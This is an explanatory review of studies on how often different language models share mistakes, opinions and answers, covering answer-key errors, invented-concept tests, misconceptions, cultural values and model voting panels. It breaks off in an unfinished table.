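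Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One physics question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer is based on 10 million, but one million is equally standard. Two models that both use one million would appear to have made the same mistake.

Even a few errors in the answer key can greatly inflate wrong-answer agreement. Suppose two models both miss 100 questions on a four-option test and, by chance, give the same wrong answer on 33 of them. If the key is wrong on another 50 questions that both models answer correctly, both will be marked wrong on 150 questions and will have given the same answer on 83 of them, which raises their wrong-answer agreement from 33% to 55%.

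The distortion grows as models improve. If two better models really miss only 20 questions together, the same 50 errors in the key raise their wrong-answer agreement to about 81%. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models share more mistakes, and errors in answer keys could therefore produce part of this trend. They could also explain some of the mathematics problems that all 67 models missed, but they are unlikely to explain all shared mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their estimation questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing these questions changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%.

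Agreement among models can help to find errors in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every question in a set of statistics exams for which at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong entries in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or another question. A widely shared "wrong" answer is therefore a good reason to check the key, but not to assume that the models are right.

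### How much models still differ

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models of comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of questions on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used for the Hugging Face results. Among models with over 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%.

This is consistent with the evidence of shared mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right 70% of the time on ten-option questions would disagree on about half of them. The leading models disagreed less often than that, but still often enough that a second model could correct some of the first one's mistakes.

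Models can also differ widely while erring in the same direction. Yang and Wang had eight models grade essays from an experiment on a reading programme for young children. The original study, which used human graders, estimated the programme's effect at 0.44 on a standardised scale. The estimates based on the models' grades ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the original estimate.

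## Agreement on questions that have no right answer

Researchers can identify a shared mistake only if they know the correct answer, and answer keys are sometimes wrong. Questions with no correct answer avoid this problem. They also provide a control condition, a version of the experiment without the suspected cause. If models agree only because they answer correctly, they should stop agreeing when no answer is correct. Any agreement that remains must come from something else they have in common.

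Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions about real chemistry. If they agree on only 25% of questions about made-up chemistry, as they would by choosing at random, similar guessing habits probably explain little of their agreement on the real questions. But if they agree on 80% of the made-up questions, they might have agreed on most of the real ones without knowing any chemistry.

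### Questions about invented concepts

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Each model made up concepts in 17 college subjects and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, marking one of four options as correct. The paper's example is a question about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist in physics. The marked answer is the neutrino and the neutron.

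The models wrote half of the 8,840 questions directly. For the other half, they first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then a question about the paragraph. The models that answered never saw the paragraph, and the researchers shuffled the options.

The models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% of the time on the paragraph questions, compared with 25% for random choice. The best pairing of a writer and an answerer reached 96%. These figures exclude refusals, which made up about 11% of replies to direct questions and 2% to paragraph questions. On direct questions, models usually chose the marked answer most often when they or a model from their own family had written the question.

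### Clues, option order and familiarity

Zhou and colleagues answered 340 of the questions themselves to check whether the questions gave away their marked answers. They matched the marked answer on 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the paragraph questions. Clues that people can use therefore account for only 10 of the models' 29 percentage points above chance on direct questions and 30 of their 61 on paragraph questions. Experts in each subject might have found more clues.

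Length was one clue, since the marked answer was the longest option more than half the time in most models' paragraph questions. But always choosing the longest option would fall well short of 86%. The researchers also checked whether the marked answer was just the most predictable text. They had four open models rate how likely each option was as a reply to the question, without seeing the other options. The most likely option matched the marked answer on 32 to 34% of direct questions and 49 to 56% of paragraph questions, about as often as the researchers' own guesses did.

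Option order had a small effect. When the researchers kept the options in their original order, accuracy on direct questions rose by up to 10 points, mostly for models answering their own questions. Models apparently tend to put the right answer in certain positions, but the researchers had shuffled the options for the main results, which removed this clue.

The invented material also seemed to become more familiar to other models as the model inventing it wrote more. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer. Longer questions were easier too, although they may just contain more clues.

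Models could hardly have memorised the answers, because web searches for more than 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. Post-training isn't necessary for the effect, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well without it. The transformer design alone can't produce it, because older transformers such as GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues think the largest cause is that newer models learn from much larger and more similar collections of text, and extend what they have learned in similar ways. That is plausible, but older models may also have scored badly because they were poor at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

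The control isn't perfect, because real knowledge can help with a made-up question. Knowledge of physics, for example, may make a neutrino and a neutron seem a more natural pair than the alternatives. Questions about invented short stories remove most of this help. The marked answer to one, about the message hidden in an antique locket, was a secret code. On these story questions, models matched the writer 54% of the time when the questions were direct and 58% when they were about a story the models hadn't seen. The 86% for textbook paragraphs may therefore depend partly on subject knowledge, or on technical names that hint at their meaning.

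The models could often recognise invented concepts when asked directly. They usually detected the fiction more often when researchers showed them a paragraph and asked whether the concept was real than when they could choose a fifth option saying that it didn't exist. A user who asks several models what an unfamiliar term means should first ask each one whether the thing exists.

### Open-ended requests

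People often ask chatbots for things that have many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary. The researchers used an embedding model to turn the answers into vectors, then scored how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum.

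Each model often repeated itself. For 79% of the combinations of a model and a request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of their wording was identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because one company makes both.

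But any two sensible answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. The researcher Emily Wenger points out in AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* that people expect models to be similar in some ways, such as using language properly and keeping to the facts. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.1.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by pairing answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The lowest average similarities between models in the original study are therefore no higher than one would expect from answers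 with different ideas. Repeated answers from a single model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so a real effect remains, but this comparison concerns models repeating themselves more than models matching one another.

Counting how often the same idea appears gives clearer evidence of agreement between models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90.2% in the data they had from the original study. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so a typical topic would give lower figures.

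People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Supercar Blondie's *Researchers tested over 20 AI models and discovered that every chatbot thinks* describes a *PNAS Nexus* study that gave 22 models and 102 people creativity tests, such as thinking of uses for a common object. The models' answers were at least as creative as people's but varied much less from one model to another than people's did from person to person.

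### Everyday advice

In 2026 Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that when the question was which book will change your life, 73% of the answers named *Man's Search for Meaning*, Viktor Frankl's account of surviving Nazi concentration camps. On what to study, 90% recommended computer science. On where to put \$10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything named an index fund, which buys a small share of every company in a market. The experiment is one person's work, though a separate recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

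Some answers to these questions are better than others, even without an answer key. An index fund is cheap and spreads risk, so it is reasonable advice for many people, and models could agree on it because the arguments for it are good. Computer science is harder to judge, because the best subject depends on the student and on a job market that may change after a model's training ends. The book is the clearest sign of a shared tendency, because readers differ too much for one book to be the best choice for nearly three quarters of them, and the models had no information about the person asking.

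The agreement on Frankl's book may only mean that people recommend it often. Suppose 10% of the recommendations in the training text name it and no other book gets more than 5%. Models that always give the most common recommendation will all name it, whereas models that choose books in proportion to how often people recommend them will rarely agree. A small lead in the text could also become near-unanimity among models on moral and cultural views, or on a factual claim that 55% of the relevant documents support and 45% reject. Readers couldn't tell from the models' answers how divided the sources were.

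A similar problem affects a test by the website ModelCompare, which asked 14 models for their opinion of humans. According to Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026), 35 of the 41 substantive answers shared one theme, that people put things like group loyalty and social approval before truth. People have often made this criticism of themselves, so models could repeat it whether or not it is fair.

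Changing the instructions doesn't necessarily make models disagree. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they moved to the same second choice. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. When they asked for startling imagery, or for something other than what most models would write, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't increase significantly. Neely reports that the answers in Collier's experiment did change when the models were given details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with, neither of which their training text could supply.

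Other open questions produce much less agreement. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) used a tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything, such as castles in Ireland. Each model gets full credit for an item that the other models put in the same place and half credit for one they put in a different place. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement. Matching three items in order is harder than matching one, and Collier's questions may have had unusually popular answers. In either case, neither 73% nor 98% is a general rate of agreement on matters of opinion.

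### Subtracting a baseline

If agreement on invented questions measures what models share apart from knowledge, it is tempting to subtract it from their agreement on factual questions. Plain subtraction would remove too much, because models don't need to guess when they know the answer. Suppose two models both know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and both guess on the rest, where they agree with probability $g$. Their total agreement is

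$$A = k + (1-k)\,g$$

and therefore

$$k = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

Zhou and colleagues report how often models matched the question's writer, not how often they matched one another, but their figures allow a rough estimate of $g$. Two models that each match the writer on 86% of questions must agree with each other on at least 72%. Two models that each match the writer on 54% would agree with each other on about 36%, if their matches are unrelated and their other choices are spread evenly.

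If the models agree on 90% of factual questions, a $g$ of 0.72 implies that they know the answers to 64% of them, and a $g$ of 0.36 implies 84%. The estimate changes by 20 percentage points depending on whether the model that invented the questions wrote a paragraph first, even though that paragraph doesn't affect how much the models know about real subjects.

Models may also guess differently on real questions than on questions with no right answer. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia may still know that it isn't Perth. A model with this kind of partial knowledge can rule out some wrong options, so two models that are both guessing may agree because each is more likely to pick the right answer. Treating all of that agreement as a shared habit would understate what the models know.

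Learned falsehoods cause the opposite error. Models that treated the invented eye condition bixonimania as real weren't guessing, because they had found it in text. No published text describes a newly invented concept, so the baseline can't measure how often models repeat the same published mistake. Subtracting the baseline would still count agreement on such mistakes as knowledge. Exam writers also deliberately include tempting wrong options, which models may not do as well when they invent questions.

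Some evidence suggests that inventing things and making factual errors are different processes. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored the same outputs from 79 models for imagination and for hallucination (unsupported content). Higher imagination scores mostly went with less hallucination. This counts against the idea that both come from one tendency to make things up, but it isn't conclusive, because more capable models may do better on both.

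A direct test would check, across many pairs of models, whether the pairs that agree most on invented concepts also share the most mistakes on exams. The study by Tieman and Markou comes close. It found a modest relationship between the similarity of models' open-ended answers and their shared mistakes on benchmarks. If questions about invented concepts work similarly, they could help identify pairs that are somewhat more likely to fail together, but such a modest relationship wouldn't show how much of a pair's agreement on factual questions to discount.

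## Agreement on popular misconceptions and majority-culture views

Questions about popular misconceptions, unlike those about invented concepts, can show how often models repeat published mistakes, because researchers know the correct answer and the wrong one is common in text.

### How a common falsehood becomes the likeliest answer

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its writers would. Suppose that 80% of mentions of smashing a mirror in everyday writing are followed by a claim that it brings seven years of bad luck, compared with 5% in reference works. If a model treats a question about mirrors as 70% likely to come from everyday writing and 30% likely to come from a reference work, it gives the superstition a probability of $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or 57.5%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will predict bad luck every time, and so will other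 models that learned from similar text.

Post-training can correct this without teaching the model any new facts. If developers reward answers that resemble reference works, the model may come to treat such questions as having only a 10% chance of calling for everyday writing, and the probability that it answers with the superstition falls to 12.5%. But the same method can spread an error or an opinion if the people who choose and rate the answers share it.

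### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. It contrasts them with mistakes like GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, where the correct answer is 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat popular falsehoods more often.

To test this, they used 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was acceptable.

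The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

Vague answers gave small models an advantage, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness couldn't help. The selection of questions made GPT-3 look worse than it was, but the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a model family from another developer. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. For these early models, the evidence favours the shared-data explanation.

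That trend has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which the benchmark's makers published in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Even models without post-training seemed to improve with size, though this was less certain when models wrote their own answers. Models without post-training still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably explains much of the improvement.

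Multiple-choice scores may exaggerate models' progress on TruthfulQA. The old version paired one true answer with several false ones, which were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could find the true answer by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version. Models that did well on one version also did well on the other, which suggests that they hadn't relied much on picking the odd one out. But *judging by the cover* describes a classifier that can still separate the new version's true answers from its false ones by six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations. Developers may also have used questions like these in post-training, so progress on TruthfulQA may not extend to less famous misconceptions.

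### Myths about psychology and autism

Two later studies compared models with people and reached opposite conclusions.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 myths, such as that we use only 10% of our brains, were true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The paper compared these rates with human results of 63% and 51% from an earlier study of psychology students.

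The models had learned the myths as well as the refutations. The researchers had a model write a passage defending each myth. When given these passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%. Models also tended to accept more myths when the user claimed to believe them. A serious weakness of the test is that every statement was false, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

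*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) on 18 myths and 10 facts about autism, two of which were repeats. People rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as belief and converted the models' replies into percentages of agreement. The reported error rate was 36.2% for people and 44.8% for the models, with GPT-4 lowest at 41.6% and Gemini highest at 48.7%.

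The studies' results may differ because some myths have been debunked more widely than others. The 50 psychology myths come from a 2009 book written to refute them, so training text probably contains many refutations of them. In the autism study, the models reportedly did better on claims that the medical literature firmly rejects, such as that screens cause autism, than on claims about empathy and schooling. Much clinical writing on those two subjects has described autistic people by what they lack.

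The samples differed too. Nearly nine in ten of the Spanish participants had a university degree, and a fifth had a close relationship with an autistic person. The scoring may also have favoured people, because a person's neutral rating of 3 counted as no belief, while a model's hedged reply may have counted as partial agreement.

The autism study's headline figures also don't match its own data. In its results for each statement, people agreed with the 18 myths 22% of the time on average. If failing to agree with a fact also counts as an error, the rate is about 24%, still far from the reported 36.2%. The closest match is people's average agreement with all the statements, true and false, which is about 37% if each repeated statement counts once.

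If the researchers calculated the models' figure the same way, 44.8% isn't an error rate either. A model could reach it by agreeing with every fact and about 20% of the myths, which would make it slightly less prone to myths than people. Readers can't check this because the paper gives results by statement only for people. The paper's conclusion could still be right, since people did significantly better on 18 items, but the comparison of 44.8% with 36.2% is weak support for it.

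A better test would give the same people and models both sets of myths, mixed with an equal number of true statements. For models with public training data, researchers could also count the documents that support and reject each myth. If debunking is the explanation, models should accept mainly the myths that few documents reject.

### Common sense and the majority view

A model can predict that most people would agree with a statement without agreeing with it in its own answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) tested for this difference using 4,407 everyday statements. It asked 35 models about every statement and 2,046 people about 50 statements each. The questions were whether they agreed with the statement and whether they thought most other people would.

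The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. In one exception, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it, as 12 of 21 did.

Matching answers are what one would expect if models simply adopt the majority's view, but also if the majority is usually right. A statement like "A grain of sand is very small" can't distinguish these possibilities. Popular falsehoods can, because a well-informed model should reject them and still predict that most people accept them. (The "surprisingly popular" method uses this gap between belief and prediction to look for truths that most people miss.)

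The researchers scored each model by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. A model lost points whenever it was right and the majority was wrong, so these low scores don't show that the models were less accurate about the world.

### Whose values models express

Questions of value have no answer key, so researchers compare models' answers with people's survey responses. In the World Values Survey, for example, people in dozens of countries answer questions about matters such as religion and whether divorce is justifiable.

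Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries, using 19 items from the World Values Survey and a 36-item morality questionnaire. On both, the models' answers were closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese participants'. The survey comparison left out five models that refused some items. In that comparison, the lean toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

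The researchers suggest that this may be because about half of web text is in English and because Chinese developers may have distilled American models. Post-training for harmlessness may also have contributed, since the largest difference on the morality questionnaire was in care for others, which Americans and models rated much more highly than Chinese participants did.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Chinese models. It found that two Chinese models together reflected Chinese values and two American models reflected American values, although DeepSeek on its own did not fit Chinese culture well. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of twenty models because it covers only two from each country.

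Models also resemble one another. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, half of them Chinese, about 3,000 dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each possible action expressed one of ten values, such as security or tradition, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The correlations between pairs of models were all between 0.99 and 1.00, while those between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

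This contrast exaggerates how unusual the models are. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000. With only 110 answers, chance would shift a value that someone chose 10% of the time by about 3 percentage points. Averaging over people removes this noise and their real differences, and the average of the 47 Americans in the study correlated with the models at 0.99. The models therefore resembled the average American about as closely as they resembled one another. The high correlations show that the models favoured the same values overall, but not that two models chose the same action in each dilemma.

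Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They found that most models were further from even the nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). This is compatible with the near-perfect match with Americans that Huang and colleagues found, because a correlation shows whether models favour the same values as people, while distance also depends on how strongly they favour them. Post-training made models' answers more uniform and shifted their values, bringing Qwen models closer to the human average but moving early Llama models away from it.

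In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with those of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel. The models' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians, and country differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the makeup of each population. The models' answers were also closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. A model can therefore match a country's average while representing some of its people much better than others.

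Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on a standard map of countries' values, but the exact position of any one model is uncertain. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. For 42% of the model-question combinations they could assess, variation from wording and random sampling exceeded the differences between models. Even so, all ten models that answered enough questions, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be.

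### Changing the language of the question

Asking a model questions in a particular language usually brings its answers only a little closer to those of the language's speakers, which suggests that models do not simply adopt the views of whoever writes in that language. Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, only slightly reduced the lean towards American answers.

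*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models, in local languages, to predict how people in 16 societies judge everyday behaviour. Using local languages modestly improved the predictions and made them vary more between societies. In a closer check with four societies, this extra variation matched real differences better in two models but not in the other two. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that asking in a user's native language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. A change of answer therefore doesn't show that a model has moved closer to local opinion.

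### What every list leaves out

Models can share a point of view even when their answers overlap little. AlgorithmWatch asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 important dates in world history and collected more than 70,000 entries. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18 events out of 100, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14.

But the lists left out many of the same events. They mentioned the fall of Rome in 476 hundreds of times but never mentioned the fall of Angkor in 1431. Nearly all of them included the destruction of Hiroshima, but none included the British destruction of Benin City in 1897. A reader could spot an obvious error, such as an entry from OpenAI's model about settlements on Mars in 2045, but comparing several lists would not have revealed events missing from all of them.

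Post-training can preserve such gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary much more than many leading models' answers, and that the usual ways of collecting preferences miss this variety. If raters can choose only between two similar answers, their choices can't show that they would have preferred something else.

### Facts, values and informed consensus

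Evidence can show that the majority is wrong about a fact, but a pure question of value may have no independent answer, in which case agreement among models shows whose view prevails in their training. Many questions combine fact and value. Whether corporal punishment harms children is largely a question of fact, but whether parents may ever use it also depends on how much weight one gives to obedience, tradition and a child's wellbeing. If ten models agree that it is unjustifiable, their agreement may reflect good research, a moral view common among their trainers, or both.

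One argument for repeating the majority view is that an informed majority is usually right. This argument is strong when many people have examined the evidence separately, could have discovered that the view was wrong, and wrote enough of the training text to outweigh popular error. Post-training can help by rewarding answers that follow what these people wrote. The argument is much weaker when most documents copy a few others, when the people with relevant experience have written little, or when the evidence has changed since a model's training.

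One of the 50 psychology myths is that stress is the main cause of ulcers. Many doctors believed this until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Models trained on the medical literature of 1975 would probably have shared the experts' error. Today's literature includes the later research, so models trained on it can agree with the experts and be right.

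## Panels and majority votes tested against known answers

Researchers test how often panels of models agree on a wrong answer by giving them questions with known answers and comparing the majority's answers with each member's.

### How a panel works

Panel members either judge existing work, such as by deciding which of two chatbot replies is better, or answer a question themselves without seeing anyone else's attempt. All members normally get the same instructions and answer separately, and a program then counts the votes. The program can count multiple-choice votes by comparing option letters, but for mathematics it must also recognise equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

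A panel usually adopts the answer with the most votes. A weighted vote counts members with better records more heavily, which requires an answer key for at least some questions. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each member's reliability from the votes alone. It starts with provisional answers, calculates how often each member disagrees with them, reweights the votes and repeats. If most members share an error, the method can overestimate their reliability because they agree.

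In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different developers. Kohli reports that these panels beat single large judges on six datasets, but points out that Verga's team compared the panels with the average individual judge, which is easier to beat than a panel's best member.

### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, 100 people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. In RewardBench, the models picked the better of two replies.

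| Test | Panel | Best judge | Panel if votes were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The column for independent votes comes from a simulation that kept each judge's own pattern of mistakes and allowed for harder and easier items, but drew every vote separately. The real panels scored 7 to 22 percentage points lower than the simulated ones.

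On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

None of the obvious remedies worked well. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points, and the Dawid–Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, because the two models in each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors came from different companies. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

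The panel still had some value. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so voting was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Nobody could have identified the best judge without the answer key, and it differed between datasets, with Qwen3-32B doing best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

Some of the judges' errors are also debatable. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Where all nine judges missed the most common human label, about half of their wrong choices were "contradiction", a label that people chose much less often. The models may share a stricter reading of that word. But even on the 179 clearer items, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity can't fully explain the errors.

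### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest scored 0.577. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, lower than four of the individual models but well above the 15-model average of 0.746.

Fifteen independent voters with these scores would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The real panel did much worse because its members often failed on the same questions and usually chose the same wrong option.

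At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but random guessing would produce about the same figure. If fifteen people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, or show that a better voting rule could find them.

Some questions were also unfair. Several of the hardest depended on a document the models hadn't received or on a recent court ruling, and one answer option contained the phrase "thirty percent (10%)". These flaws affected only a few questions, so they can't explain most of the panel's mistakes.

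### Diagnosing students' difficulties

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 agreed with one another more than with experts about why students had made mistakes in excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts' settled labels, the models' majority vote scored 0.568, slightly lower than Gemini's 0.597 alone.

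All three models too often diagnosed a "conceptual gap", meaning the student had a wrong mathematical idea. In one excerpt, a student correctly worked out two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The experts said there wasn't enough information to diagnose anything, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Overall, the experts withheld a diagnosis for 21% of excerpts and the models for only 9 to 10%.

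The size of the problem is uncertain because the experts' initial agreement was only 0.588 and the excerpts overrepresented cases that were hard to classify.

### Jurors that solve the problem

The best results for voting come from mathematics. Liu had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then acted as jurors and solved the problem without seeing those solutions. The method selects the solution whose answer matches the answers of the most jurors.

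Liu compared this with taking the most common answer among the 12 and with asking Qwen to score its own solutions. The last column below shows how often at least one of the 12 was correct, which is the most any selection method could achieve.

| Test | Problems | Most common answer | Qwen's own scoring | Jury | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
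| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The jury was the best selector on all five tests. It also matched or beat four models trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, the strongest of these reached 95.6% and the jury 96.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems, so the OlympiadBench result is more reliable.

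The jurors might simply have been better at mathematics than Qwen, so Liu compared mixed panels with repeated samples from a single model, keeping average accuracy the same. Variety among the models raised scores by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but by little or nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

The same approach can be applied to computer code, where two programs count as agreeing if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. When four models' programs all agreed, the chosen program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. But overall, the panel's choices passed 90.9% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for its best member.

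### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Liu derives a panel's accuracy from three quantities: the members' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the probability $s$ that a model's wrong answer is the common one. Liu assumes that all other wrong answers differ from one another.

Suppose that $C$ of the $M$ models are right and that $A$ of the rest give the common wrong answer. The panel is right if at least one model is right and the common error doesn't get more votes than the correct answer:

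$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{c=1}^{M} P(C=c)\,P(A \le c \mid C=c)$$

$P(C=c)$ follows from the assumption, described earlier, that the correlation comes from differences in difficulty. The calculation also gives the probability that every model is wrong in the same way, which Liu calls the shared-error floor. With $k = 1/\rho - 1$,

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that, if they are, they all give the common wrong answer. For four models with $a = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the product is 9.3%. The panel is then unanimous and wrong on 0.6% of questions if $s$ is 0.5, and on 6.1% if $s$ is 0.9.

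The formula allows for only one common wrong answer, which fits MMLU-Pro poorly because its ten options can include several tempting wrong answers. It predicted a floor of 41% on that benchmark, but the actual figure was 14.3%. Liu therefore measured a separate share $s_j$ for each common wrong answer and replaced $s^M$ with the sum of the $s_j^M$, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%.

With this change, predicted accuracy was too high on all seven tests, by 2.8 points on average and by about 10 points at worst, on AIME 2025. One reason may be that the formula counts every tie as a win for the correct answer. Measuring its inputs requires an answer key, though Liu estimates that a few hundred questions are enough.

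The floor limits what unanimity can show. These are the results when four models answered directly:

| Test | All four agreed | Right when all agreed | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
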